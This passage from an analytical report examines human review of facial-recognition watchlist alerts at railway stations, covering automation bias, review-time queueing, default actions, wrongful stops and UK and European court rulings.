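Kokje and colleagues found no significant effect when they reduced the share of mismatched pairs from 50% to 10% and then 5%. Participants saw only four mismatched pairs in one of the two reduced conditions and two in the other, so the test could have missed even a fairly large effect.

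For a watchlist, the balance that matters is between correct and false alerts. In the Western Australian trial, nearly all the alerts were correct, so an operator there would come to expect a correct match and might overlook the exceptions. If most alerts are false, the operator may dismiss the rare correct one. A force that changes its threshold or its list may therefore change how its operators judge faces, even if their instructions stay the same.

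### Should the more accurate judge decide alone?

If a machine is right more often than the person checking it, the check may do more harm than good. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, leaving the decision to the machine would have cut the error rate from 21.1% to 7.7%. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used a system that was right about every pair, and none of their participants did as well. This is a good argument for letting the machine decide whether two clear photographs show the same person, as passport gates already do when they let people through.

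A reviewer who is far less accurate than the software overall can still remove many of its false watchlist alerts, because the reviewer sees only the few faces that the software has flagged. In the earlier example of 300,000 passengers, the software was right about more than 99.99% of them, but most of its alerts were wrong.

The table applies the rates measured by Howard and colleagues to that example, assuming that staff approach everyone whose alert the reviewer accepts. The last row shows the results for a worse reviewer, who catches only half the false alerts, which is close to the best estimate for operators in the older London trial.

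| Who decides | Listed people approached | Wrong people approached | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 2.7 | 5 | 35% |
| Reviewer, no label | 1.9 | 0.95 | 67% |
| Reviewer told "same person" | 1.9 | 1.25 | 61% |
| Reviewer who catches half the false alerts | 1.9 | 2.5 | 44% |

Even the worst of these reviewers prevents half of the mistaken stops, but also dismisses more than a quarter of the correct alerts. A force looking for someone who poses an immediate danger might reasonably decide to approach everyone the software flags.

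The benefit depends on the reviewer and the software making different mistakes. If a poor image caused an error only in the software, a person might reject the false alert at once. But when two people look alike, the reviewer could make the same mistake as the software. Howard and colleagues warn that people and algorithms may respond to similar facial features. An algorithm's similarity scores helped them choose their difficult pairs, so their volunteers saw some lookalikes, but real false alerts at a high threshold could be even harder to judge.

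Another method is to have a person and a machine compare the faces separately, then combine the two answers. Fysh and Bindemann describe a 2007 experiment in which this gave nearly perfect results. A person who has not seen the machine's answer cannot be swayed by it, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence.

Hiding the software's decision from operators would be difficult on a concourse, because they receive an alert only when the software has found a match. A police force could mix in test alerts that pair images of two different people, so that operators could no longer assume the software had found a match. The force could also use these tests to measure how many false alerts each operator catches. The tests would take up operators' time, so the force would have to run them when the concourse was quiet.

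Showing the similarity score seems to help less. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, with 75 participants, adding a score to the machine's answer raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The gain came from cases where the machine was right, and the score did not help people catch the machine's mistakes. Mueller and colleagues found that people were less inclined to answer "same" when they saw a score without a yes-or-no answer.

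A person can also use evidence that the software does not have. An operator may know that the wanted man is much taller than the passenger or was arrested an hour ago. The operator can then reject a false match even when the faces look identical.

Other information can make the decision worse. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, all of them innocent. They thought a candidate looked more like the criminal if they had read that this person had committed similar crimes, although the researchers had assigned the histories at random. Randomly assigned similarity scores had a similar effect. When shown scores, 74% of participants picked out one of the innocent people.

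That result matters for British Transport Police, because their alerts show why the person is on the list. Officers need to know the reason before they approach someone who may be violent. But the system could show the two faces first and the reason only after the operator has recorded a judgement, which would add only a second or two.

Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person in charge. A police force can ask an officer to explain a decision, and it can retrain or discipline one who keeps making bad ones. Being accountable doesn't make the officer better at comparing faces. If the force gives an officer a few seconds and a screen that shows "match", the officer may take the blame for a mistake that many people would have made.

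### From a laptop to a concourse

The experiments with online volunteers and students are good evidence about how people compare faces. White and colleagues found no advantage for officers who used face recognition every day. Several research groups have found the same bias towards a machine's answer with different faces and instructions, so it would be surprising if police operators did not share it.

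The exact percentages may not apply to operators, because accuracy depends heavily on how difficult the pictures are. Unaided participants were right about 85% of the time in one experiment and 65% in another. An operator may have to compare an old custody photograph with an image taken from a high mast, which would make the task harder. But the operator can look back at both pictures after reading the alert, which Hua and colleagues did not allow participants to do.

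The pattern of work also differs. The students who got worse over 1,000 pairs judged faces continuously, somewhat like an officer at a busy passport desk. For operators in the London stations, the difficulty would be staying ready for something that almost never happens, which the experiments on long sessions did not test.

Officers also have more at stake than volunteers, who lose nothing by answering "same" too readily. An officer who does so may have to apologise to a stranger in front of a crowd. That could make officers more careful, or keener to find grounds for a stop they have already begun.

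An officer who reaches the passenger can see the face move, ask for a name and look at a bank card or a work pass. These checks are probably more reliable than a few extra seconds spent comparing two photographs, but the officer has to stop the passenger first.

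## What happens when no one can review in time

A passenger may reach the station exit before anyone has finished comparing the pictures. The outcome then depends on the default action, which is what the system does if no one makes a decision in time. One possible default is to do nothing. British Transport Police use this default, so the passenger carries on if no officer acts on an alert.

### Approval, veto and notice afterwards

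Engineers often use a ten-level scale to describe how people and machines share decisions. Sheridan and Verplank devised it while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles (*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, 1978). The table paraphrases the common shortened version.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
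| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

Suppose a station connects its ticket barriers to a watchlist camera. At level 5, a barrier shuts only after an operator presses "yes". At level 6, it shuts after ten seconds unless the operator presses "no". At level 7, it shuts at once and the operator gets a message.

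The operator could have the same screen, training and pictures at levels 5 and 6. If the operator doesn't answer, the passenger walks through at level 5, because the system needs approval to act, but the barrier shuts at level 6, because the system acts unless the operator vetoes it.

A veto is therefore only useful if the operator has time to review the match. If a review takes 20 seconds and the barrier shuts after ten, the passenger is already stuck when the operator finds out whether the match was good. The system is nominally at level 6 but works like level 7. The operator could veto every alert without looking, but that would effectively turn the system off.

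The British Transport Police trial is at about level 4, because the software suggests a match and officers do everything after that. A passport gate is closer to level 7 for most adults, since it opens without approval while an officer watches on a screen. For children aged 12 to 17, the same gates were at level 5 when inspectors examined them in 2020, because an officer had to authorise each child.

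Some researchers think the scale does more harm than good. Canellas and Haga (2020) note that critics want to discard it, and that Sheridan himself said he never intended it as "a prescription for designing automation". Its single number doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. A later version rates four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The station cameras and software do nearly all of the gathering and analysis, while officers choose the action and carry it out. The original scale is still a good way to find out what happens when nobody answers an alert.

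### Thirty seconds to the exit

If a camera is 45 metres from a station exit, a passenger walking at 1.3 metres per second gets from the camera to the exit in about 35 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds of that to produce an alert, the operator has about 30 seconds left.

An operator who averages 20 seconds per review might seem to have enough time. But some pairs of faces are obviously different, while others need a long look. A common way to represent this variation is the exponential distribution, which has many short reviews and a few very long ones. If *m* is the review rate, here one every 20 seconds, the share of reviews that last longer than *t* seconds is

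e^(−*mt*)

For 30 seconds, this is e^(−1.5), or about 22%, so more than one alert in five would be too late even if the operator started reviewing each one immediately.

Other alerts make the delay worse. Let *a* be the average rate at which alerts arrive, and suppose they arrive at random and the operator takes them in order. The share still unreviewed after *t* seconds is then

e^(−(*m* − *a*)*t*)

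The formula comes from the number of alerts already in the queue. Over a long period, the operator is busy for a share *a*/*m* of the time, which must be less than 1 or the queue will grow without limit. The probability that *n* alerts are ahead of a new one is (1 − *a*/*m*)(*a*/*m*)^*n*. Each review the operator finishes therefore has a 1 − *a*/*m* chance of being the new alert's, however many reviews came before it. The operator finishes reviews at a rate of *m*, so the new alert's review finishes at a rate of *m*(1 − *a*/*m*), which is *m* − *a*.

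With an alert every 40 seconds, the operator misses the window for about 47% of alerts (e^(−0.75)). The average time from alert to decision is 40 seconds, twice the length of a review, even though the operator is idle half the time.

| One alert every | Share of time the operator is busy | Share of alerts not reviewed within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3% | 23% |
| 2 minutes | 17% | 29% |
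| 1 minute | 33% | 37% |
| 40 seconds | 50% | 47% |
| 25 seconds | 80% | 74% |

A second operator sharing the queue would reduce the share of late reviews from 47% to about 25%. Adding more operators could not bring it below 22%, because each review would take just as long. Halving the average review time to 10 seconds would reduce it to about 11%, even with one operator. But quicker decisions could be less accurate, especially if the operator has only a few seconds for each pair.

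The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption, not based on measurements of police operators' review times. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, an operator who was free when an alert arrived would never miss the window. But if alerts arrived at random, every 40 seconds on average, some would have to wait for earlier reviews to finish, and the operator would still miss the window for about 36% of all alerts.

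A passenger running at 3 metres per second reaches the exit in 15 seconds, which leaves the operator 10. With the original queue, about 78% of reviews would then finish too late. The operator would also have less time to find out whether the passenger is running to catch a train or to avoid the police.

The London trial produced alerts far less often than every 40 seconds. Its cameras scanned roughly 5,000 faces an hour, so even at the guide figure of 0.1% they would have produced only about five false alerts an hour. Around 18 such concourses together would produce 90 an hour, or one every 40 seconds. A long queue is therefore more likely in a control room covering many stations than with a team on one concourse. The London operators had one alert in six months, so they had no queue, but they could still have taken too long to review that alert.

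### Alert volume at Willesden Green

The queue formula assumes that the operator is always waiting for the next alert. A trial at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, shows what can happen when the people receiving alerts have other work. Transport for London's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* covers October 2022 to September 2023. The trial used software without face recognition to check pictures from the station's cameras, which were about 20 years old, for events such as a fall, an unattended bag or someone climbing over a ticket gate.

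The system generated over 44,000 alerts. More than 26,000 were for fare evasion, sometimes over 300 in a day. Transport for London had planned for its revenue staff to acknowledge these alerts, but there were so many, and the detections were so accurate, that it set the system to acknowledge them automatically.

Transport for London dropped a planned human check because there were too many alerts. This did little harm, since the software took no action against passengers. Transport for London had also agreed with trade unions not to send these alerts to station staff, who might have met with violence if they confronted people. The decision would have mattered much more if the software had been able to lock a gate.

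Station supervisors received the other 19,000 or so alerts, about 55 a day. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would have taken only 18 minutes a day. Yet staff acknowledged only a little over 60% of alerts, some of them hours or days later. Transport for London then set the system to acknowledge an alert automatically after an hour without a response.

Lack of time alone can't explain why some alerts went unanswered. Supervisors already had several applications to watch on one desktop screen, so the project team put a tablet beside it to show the alerts. Using the system was voluntary, and some supervisors did not want it. Others worked at the station so rarely that they forgot their login details. Responses declined in the later months. A station that calculated its staffing needs only from the daily number of alerts and the length of a review would have concluded that it had plenty of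 staff.

Transport for London's system produced over 4,500 safeguarding alerts, which were among the most urgent, but staff acknowledged only 36% of them. The system sent these alerts when, for example, someone stayed beyond the yellow line on a platform for more than 30 seconds. Transport for London had based some of the time limits on behaviour before past suicide attempts. Staff acknowledged 63% of the 720 alerts for crime and antisocial behaviour, most of which were about bicycles and e-scooters. These totals include staff simulations. Supervisors may have responded to some alerts without pressing the button to acknowledge them, since they made many more announcements telling people to step back from the line.

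Even correct alerts could waste staff time. The software accurately detected people passing through a gate at the end of a platform, but many were train drivers who had reason to be there. It also detected litter well, but those alerts annoyed staff so much that the project team turned them off. Supervisors could mark an alert as "Valid (No Action Required)". That category would also be useful in a watchlist system, where a correct match may not need a response.

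The software was designed to detect tailgating, when one person follows another through a ticket gate on a single ticket. It often flagged parents and children going through together, especially around school hours. Transport for London marked these alerts as invalid and changed the software to ignore tailgating by anyone shorter than the gate.

The headline of City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* attributes these mistakes to the police trial that began in 2026, but the article places them in earlier trials at stations including Willesden Green. Transport for London says the police system only looks for people on a British Transport Police watchlist, so it would not flag a child for walking close to a parent.

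### Four default actions

A station that expects to be unable to review some alerts in time has to choose what happens to those passengers. In the example, the operator would fail to review 47 of every 100 alerts in time. If 35% of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example of 300,000 passengers, about 16 of those 47 passengers would be wanted and 31 would have been flagged by mistake. Letting all 47 pass would miss the 16 wanted people, but any other default would also affect the 31 flagged by mistake.

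| Default action | Effect on the wrong person | Effect on a wanted person | What a late review can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let pass | None | Leaves the station | Police can look for the person elsewhere |
| Refer to a desk | A short delay and some questions | Staff can check, unless the person walks away | Staff can end the check |
| Hold at a gate | Stuck in public, perhaps with a queue behind | Can't leave by that route, but knows something is wrong | Staff can open the gate |
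| Dispatch police | Officers may confront an innocent person | Officers may arrive in time | The control room can recall the officers before they arrive |

Referral already works as the default at passport gates, where travellers expect to show a document and an officer is nearby. A railway station could send passengers to a staffed barrier, but the staff there would need the training and legal authority to do more than ask for a ticket.

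The main advantage of referral is that it gives the operator more time. If a referral takes two minutes and the operator keeps working on the alert, the review window grows from 30 seconds to 150, and the share of alerts still unreviewed at the end falls from 47% to about 2%. Just under half of the wrongly matched passengers would have to wait, but the operator would look at the pictures for nearly all of them before the referral ended.

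Holding someone at a gate also gives the operator more time, but it is harder on the passenger. The gate may block other people, and it would have to open in an emergency. Holding is not useful if staff have left the gates open. At Willesden Green, Transport for London received regular reports of when the gates were open because of staff availability. Referral and holding would both have failed at those times unless the station had some other way to stop people.

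Sending police can be useful if the passenger has boarded a train and officers can meet it at the next station. The operator then has until the train arrives to recall them. The message to the officers should say that nobody has checked the match, because they may otherwise reasonably assume that a colleague has.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A station can compare these defaults by estimating the cost of each mistake. Let *q* be the chance that a match is correct, *A* the cost of wrongly acting and *B* the cost of wrongly not acting. If the system acts, the average cost is (1 − *q*)*A*, because acting is a mistake only when the match is wrong. If it does nothing, the average cost is *qB*. Acting has the lower average cost when

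(1 − *q*)*A* < *qB*

Adding *qA* to both sides gives *A* < *q*(*A* + *B*), so the system should act only if

*q* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

When *q* is 35%, acting is worthwhile if wrongly doing nothing costs more than about 1.9 times as much as wrongly acting.

The next table uses invented harm scores. Letting a wanted person leave counts as 20 points. For simplicity, every action succeeds if the match is correct. The last row is for comparison, because software can't detain anyone itself.

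| Action | Cost of wrongly acting | Chance of a correct match needed | Average cost per alert when 35% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let pass | None | None | 7 |
| Refer to a desk | 2 | 9% | 1.3 |
| Hold at a gate | 10 | 33% | 6.5 |
| Dispatch police | 30 | 60% | 19.5 |
| Detain | 200 | 91% | 130 |

Given these harms, a 35% chance of a correct match is easily enough to justify a desk check but far too low to justify detention. 65 of every 100 people detained on that basis would be the wrong people. A short conversation at a desk could be acceptable even though most passengers sent there had done nothing wrong.

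Holding someone at a gate narrowly passes the test, which only compares an action with doing nothing. A desk check is much better than either holding the person or doing nothing. Even if one in five wanted people walked away from the desk, the average loss from desk checks would rise only to 2.7 points.

The 35% figure is also an average, and the lowest-scoring alerts are much less reliable. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold reduced false alerts from 5 to 1 and correct alerts from 2.7 to about 2.5, so only about 6% of the alerts it removed were correct. That is below the 9% needed for a desk check, so the station should let those passengers go, even though a desk check looks worthwhile for alerts as a whole.

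Above the stricter threshold, about 71% of alerts were correct. With the invented costs, that would be enough to justify dispatching police but still not detaining anyone. Ideally, a station would calculate *q* separately for each range of scores, but with about eight alerts per 300,000 passengers, it would need many deployments to do this with any confidence.

### Rights and unequal costs

The rule can justify almost anything if *B* is large enough. Some people who could be on a watchlist are dangerous, such as British Transport Police's example of a person under a Sexual Harm Prevention Order (a court order that restricts sex offenders) who is travelling through London to commit an offence against a child. If the police valued missing such a person at 2,000 points, the chance of a correct match needed for detention would fall to 9%, and ten of every eleven people they detained could be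 innocent.

An innocent passenger should keep the right not to be detained even if they resemble someone dangerous. The police can give that danger more weight when deciding how quickly to respond or how many officers to send. But they should first rule out any action they have no legal grounds for, and only then weigh the possible harms to choose among the rest. British Transport Police already rule out arrests, searches and detention based on an alert alone, however high its score.

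The rule also adds up harms that fall on different people. A wrongly matched passenger bears *A*, while *B* may fall on someone the wanted person later harms. The force that chooses the threshold bears little of either, apart from complaints and wasted time. It may underestimate the harm of stopping strangers, especially if few of them complain.

Some passengers may bear *A* repeatedly. A commuter whose face often triggers false matches could be sent to a desk every morning. Two points may be a fair estimate for a single check, but the total over a year of workdays would be in the hundreds. To stop flagging this commuter, the system would have to store biometric data about them, even though they had done nothing wrong.

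No calculation can determine how many points to assign to a missed funeral or a public accusation. But a force could publish its estimates so passengers and courts could see what it had assumed. Someone who thought ten points was too low for being trapped at a gate could then dispute that figure, instead of arguing about whether the algorithm is "accurate".

### Automatic action on a watchlist match

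There is no confirmed case of a transport hub letting a face match on a watchlist shut a gate, block a ticket or dispatch police without human approval. There is also no confirmed case since 2025 of a hub giving such powers to AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out several steps themselves. Such systems may still exist, because an operator may not reveal how it has connected its cameras to its gates.

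Passport gates are the clearest documented case of automatic action, but they stay shut when a face fails to match the passport, not when it matches a face on a watchlist.

In their trial, British Transport Police have ruled out acting automatically on a match. Similarly, Transport for London's station staff at Willesden Green were to decide how to deal with each incident. Neither commitment applies to other operators.

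An agent connected to a watchlist system could in principle read an alert, cancel the passenger's ticket and call the police within a second. A single approval at the start would be a weak safeguard, because some of these actions can do much more harm than others. Each would need its own threshold and default, as if a separate system were carrying it out.

### Safeguards and their limits

The easiest safeguard to justify is a default that staff can reverse. For example, a referral could end automatically after two minutes unless someone has found a reason to continue, so that an unanswered alert doesn't delay a passenger indefinitely. But staff can't reverse the harm if a passenger misses the last train while waiting, so even a mild default needs a way to deal with people in a hurry.

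Stricter thresholds for more serious actions would reduce the number of people who suffer the worst mistakes. However, the software can still confuse identical twins at a strict threshold, so a very high score might justify sending officers to ask questions, but not treating the person's identity as settled.

The length of the watchlist should depend on how many alerts the staff can review. British Transport Police require commanders to balance the two but give no figures. The queue formula can supply one. If a force accepts that a share *L* of alerts will miss the review window, the highest alert rate one operator can handle is

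*a* = *m* − ln(1/*L*) / *t*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 20-second reviews and a 30-second window, keeping the late share to 30% allows about one alert every 100 seconds. Keeping it to 25% allows only one every four and a half minutes. A target of 20% is impossible with any watchlist, because 22% of reviews take too long even without a queue.

To meet a stricter target, the force would have to speed up the reviews or move the cameras. A 46-second window would reduce the late share to about 10% when there is no queue, but at a walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, the cameras would have to be 66 metres from the exit instead of 45. Many stations may not have the space. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random, but hundreds of passengers may cross the concourse together when a train comes in, so a force would need more capacity than the formula predicts.

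Alerts should expire once the operator can no longer affect the outcome. In the example with one alert every 40 seconds, removing each alert after 30 seconds would cut the share of alerts that miss the window from 47% to about 31%, because the operator would no longer spend time on passengers who have already gone. The change is simple, but it doesn't help find a wanted person whose alert expires.

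The system should record an expired alert as unreviewed. At Willesden Green, automatic acknowledgement cleared old alerts, and the project review counted many of these separately from those supervisors received. Without that distinction, a manager could see a list of acknowledged alerts and think staff had looked at all of them.

The person watching the alerts also needs a control that stops automatic actions at once, without going through a commander. In the British Transport Police trial, an operator reports a suspected fault to the Bronze commander, who may then have to pass it to the Silver commander. That may be quick enough when officers make every decision, but it would be too slow if the software were shutting gates. Halting the system should also release anyone it is holding, and staff would have to contact any officers it had already sent.

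The software could stop when nobody is logged in to review alerts, much as passport gates don't operate unless someone is logged in at the monitoring desk. Because an operator can be logged in without paying attention, the software could also stop when the number of unreviewed alerts reaches a set limit. This would catch some cases where the operator had left the desk or could not keep up.

A halt control also works only if somebody notices the fault. During the Willesden Green trial, one of the graphics processors that analysed the pictures stopped working, and the project team took a few days to notice that some expected alerts were missing. Other faults took the system offline. Transport for London responded with regular reports on whether each camera was working and how many pictures it was sending. Test alerts would also help, since they would check the whole system, including the operator.

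A log should record when the alert appeared, when the operator opened the pictures, what the operator decided and when the system acted. A force could then count how often the system acted before the operator decided. If this happened for half of all alerts, calling the system "human-supervised" would be misleading, even if someone eventually reviewed them all.

British Transport Police already log every alert, but for automatic actions it would be essential to record exactly when the pictures opened and when the operator approved. A long run of approvals within a second of the pictures opening would be good evidence that the operator hadn't compared the faces properly, though the times alone couldn't prove that a proper comparison had taken place.

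## Travellers stopped after a match, and what courts have ruled

A wrong match should be easiest to correct once the police have stopped the traveller and can check documents and their own records. In the cases below, one correction took half an hour and another took a year.

### Half an hour at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson was leaving London Bridge station after a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to keep teenagers away from knife crime. Police stopped him and told him he was a wanted man, according to Ball (2026) in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*.

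The Metropolitan Police stopped Thompson after their cameras matched his face with a picture of his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest because he had broken his bail conditions after allegedly causing Thompson serious injuries.

The fullest account of Thompson's stop is in the High Court's later judgment in his case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they kept questioning him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking the Police National Computer, the national police records system, for information about his brother. Thompson also showed them a picture of his passport on his phone. According to Ball, the stop lasted 30 minutes.

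Thompson's own account, in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment*, is less favourable to the officers. He says he cooperated and that his bank cards and passport did not convince them. Both accounts could be true if the officers accepted the passport only after checking the computer.

The software mistook Thompson for his brother, an error a careful reviewer might also have made. The officers' response is harder to excuse. They had good reason to ask Thompson a few questions, since his brother was accused of a violent offence. But once they doubted the match, they should have searched their records before threatening to arrest him over his fingerprints.

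The match threshold that day was 0.60, and the force has since raised it to 0.64. The judgment doesn't give Thompson's similarity score, so nobody can tell from it whether the higher threshold would have prevented the alert.

### Two arrests in Russia

In April 2026, police at Moscow Station in St Petersburg ran up behind rock musician Dmitry Galyanskikh and detained him. Meduza's *St. Petersburg facial recognition system mistakes rock musician for Ukrainian journalist* (2026) reports that the system had matched him with Dmytro Gordon, a journalist on Russia's wanted list. An officer felt his hair and stubble to check for a disguise. The police then released him, and he caught his train.

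The details of the stop come from Galyanskikh's own Telegram post, but a police spokeswoman confirmed the mistake and said he looked very similar to Gordon. Neither mentioned anyone comparing the pictures before the officers set off, so either nobody made that check or the resemblance also misled whoever did.

The search for a disguise shows how a face-to-face check can fail to correct a wrong match. An officer who suspects a disguise can explain away almost any difference between the man and the photograph. Checking whether the man's stubble comes off could confirm the suspicion, but it can't prove that he is somebody else.

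In February 2023 police arrested Alexander Tsvetkov, a hydrologist, at Moscow's Domodedovo airport, on the plane that had brought him and his colleagues back from a work trip. According to TASS's *Moscow court releases suspect after AI-induced arrest*, a program had found his photograph 55% identical to an image of the suspect in four murders committed about 20 years earlier. The Russian outlet NeMoskva (2024) describes the image as a composite sketch based on the accounts of two supposed witnesses, one of whom had taken part in the crimes.

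Neither outlet reports that an airport camera recognised Tsvetkov, and the police may have known which flight he was on. His case is therefore evidence of what can follow from a weak match, but not of how well airport cameras work. A score of 55% against a sketch is weak because a large collection of photographs could easily contain many men who looked that much like the drawing.

Tsvetkov's employer confirmed that he had been travelling for work in other regions at the time of the murders. His colleagues gave statements, and there were photographs from the expedition. The investigators believed none of it. The Prosecutor General's Office eventually concluded that they had not checked the alibi properly.

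On 4 December 2023, human rights activist Eva Merkacheva raised the case with President Putin at a public meeting. A week later, TASS reported that a court had released Tsvetkov after ten months in detention. He still could not use a mobile phone or the internet, and the authorities did not drop the charges until 27 February 2024.

The investigators had months, documents and witnesses, but they trusted the match over everything that contradicted it, so more time to review it would not have helped him. He was released so soon after the meeting with Putin that political attention probably helped him more than the ordinary checks did.

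### The right face with the wrong record

Thompson, Galyanskikh and Tsvetkov were all mistaken for someone else. A traveller can also get into trouble if the software recognises him correctly but the police have attached his photograph to another man's record.

Suppose a clerk confuses two men with the same surname and puts one man's photograph on the other's arrest warrant. When the innocent man walks through a station, the software matches him with his own photograph. An operator compares the pictures and correctly decides that they show the same person. A more skilled operator would reach the same answer with more confidence, and a stricter threshold wouldn't help, because a man's face usually scores high against his own picture.

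To catch this mistake, an officer has to check the accusation as well as the face. The date of birth or identity number on the original warrant might show that the court wanted somebody else. Looking up the watchlist entry again would only repeat the error. Even the man's passport could appear to confirm the match if the clerk had copied his name into the record along with his photograph.

The outdated immigration refusals at Luton and Stansted were a milder example. The gates identified those travellers correctly, but officers at the desk still had to find out that the refusals no longer applied.

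### When the match is correct

A Russian court had sentenced Gordon, a journalist, in his absence to 14 years in prison on charges that included spreading "fake" information about the Russian military. If the software at the St Petersburg station had correctly matched him, he could have been imprisoned partly for what he had published, a far worse outcome than Galyanskikh faced after the false match.

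Amnesty International's *Russia* reports that Moscow police detained several activists and journalists whom face recognition had identified at a peaceful demonstration in support of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar use in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Glukhin staged a peaceful one-man protest in the Moscow metro. The police identified him from pictures online, found him in the metro a few days later and arrested him. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of the protest. The European Court accepted that the police had used face recognition and found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression.

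The police had found the right man, so having a person check the match could not have prevented the violation. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with privacy only if the law provides for it and it is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as preventing crime. Using such an intrusive method to find a peaceful protester failed that test. More accurate software would have made matters worse by finding protesters more reliably.

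### What the Court of Appeal found lacking in 2020

British courts have mostly considered whether police rules are clear enough, not whether a particular match was right. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the first major case. He believed South Wales Police had scanned his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. He was not on a watchlist, and the police never stopped him.

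Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal in 2020. As Holgate and Farbey explain, the appeal judges accepted that the police had the power to use the cameras. They objected that the force's rules left too much to individual officers in two respects.

- **Who could be on the watchlist.** Suspects and people wanted on a warrant were clear enough categories. But the rules also allowed "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone.
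- **Where the cameras could go.** None of the force's documents gave any criteria for choosing a location.

Ball reports that the court also found the force had not done enough about possible racial or sex bias to meet its legal duty to promote equality. The third successful ground concerned the force's data protection impact assessment.

The judges accepted that clear local policies could be enough without an Act of Parliament, which disappointed campaigners. They also approved of the immediate, automatic deletion of data from people who trigger no alert, calling this "crucial".

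Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The court considered the effect on him negligible and held that it carried no more weight because the cameras had scanned many other people. That view is reasonable for a scan that ends in deletion, but less convincing for false matches, because the expected number of people wrongly stopped rises with the number scanned.

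Big Brother Watch says the ruling found a breach of privacy rights, while the judges Holgate and Farbey write that the appeal court found no violation of Bridges' rights. Holgate and Farbey are presumably referring to the proportionality argument, since they also explain that a measure without sufficiently clear rules violates the right it interferes with.

### The 2026 ruling on the Metropolitan Police

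Thompson brought his case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. It began in May 2024 as a challenge to the policy that applied when the police stopped him. The police then replaced that policy, and in December 2024 Thompson withdrew his original claim in return for a payment, so no court has decided whether the stop at London Bridge was lawful.

Big Brother Watch credits the legal action with changing the policy. The timing only partly supports this, because the force had decided on a review in March 2024, three weeks after the stop and ten weeks before the claim. But after the case started, the force accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear. In *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, Big Brother Watch welcomes the removal of some broad watchlist categories, including "associates" of other people on the list.

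The claimants went on to challenge the new policy, and on 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected their case. The main question was whether the policy left officers so much freedom that they could choose locations on a whim. The judges held that it didn't, because it allows the cameras only for three purposes:

| Purpose | Where the cameras may go |
|---|---|
| Policing a hotspot for crime or missing persons | At the hotspot or on routes into it |
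| Protecting a public event or critical infrastructure | In or near the site, or by the nearest transport access |
| Finding a particular person | Where specific intelligence suggests the person will be |

The force relied on the second purpose when it scanned faces at Heathrow for several hours in November 2025. A senior officer must also decide that the likely benefit of each deployment justifies the intrusion.

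Most of the argument was about crime hotspots, areas some 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that part of London. An expert for the claimants calculated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of the city, and later reduced this to 62% by counting only roads and paths. The force estimated 7.6%, counting only the parts of hotspots where it could physically put the cameras.

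The judges refused to admit the expert's reports. In their view, whether a policy is clear or arbitrary doesn't depend on how much of London it covers. Their reasoning is sound on the question before them, but Londoners who want to know how often the police will scan their faces would learn more from the percentages of the city covered.

One part of Holgate and Farbey's reasoning conflicts with the evidence on error rates. The policy allows a hotspot watchlist to include some people with no connection to the area, such as those wanted by the courts. They reasoned that adding these names causes innocent people "no more or less intrusion". But longer watchlists produce more false matches, and the judgment quotes the National Physical Laboratory's estimates of that increase.

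The ruling leaves much undecided. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras or a possible link with ordinary CCTV, because they would have had to speculate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues also stress that the judges decided only the legal issues the claimants raised.

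For railway passengers, the ruling mainly shows what a lawful policy needs. It concerned the Metropolitan Police's rules, not those of British Transport Police, and did not consider a system that acts on alerts automatically. The judges relied on several human decisions, including an officer's assessment of each alert, so a force could not assume the same reasoning would cover an automatic gate.

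Thompson announced on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. Carlo said it would seek to limit the cameras to the most serious cases.

### How often it happens

These cases reached the public for unusual reasons. Carlo was at London Bridge and saw the police stop Thompson. Galyanskikh had an audience on Telegram, and an activist could speak to the president about Tsvetkov. A traveller who missed a train after a wrong match and told only his family would not appear in any list of cases, and neither would someone whose false alert an operator had dismissed. Counting publicised cases therefore does not show how many errors occur or what share of them cause serious harm.

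The Metropolitan Police's own figures are a better guide. The force gave the High Court these counts:

| Period | Match threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60 until July, then raised in two steps to 0.64 | 1 per 33,435 faces; 2.1% of alerts |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None among 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12 |

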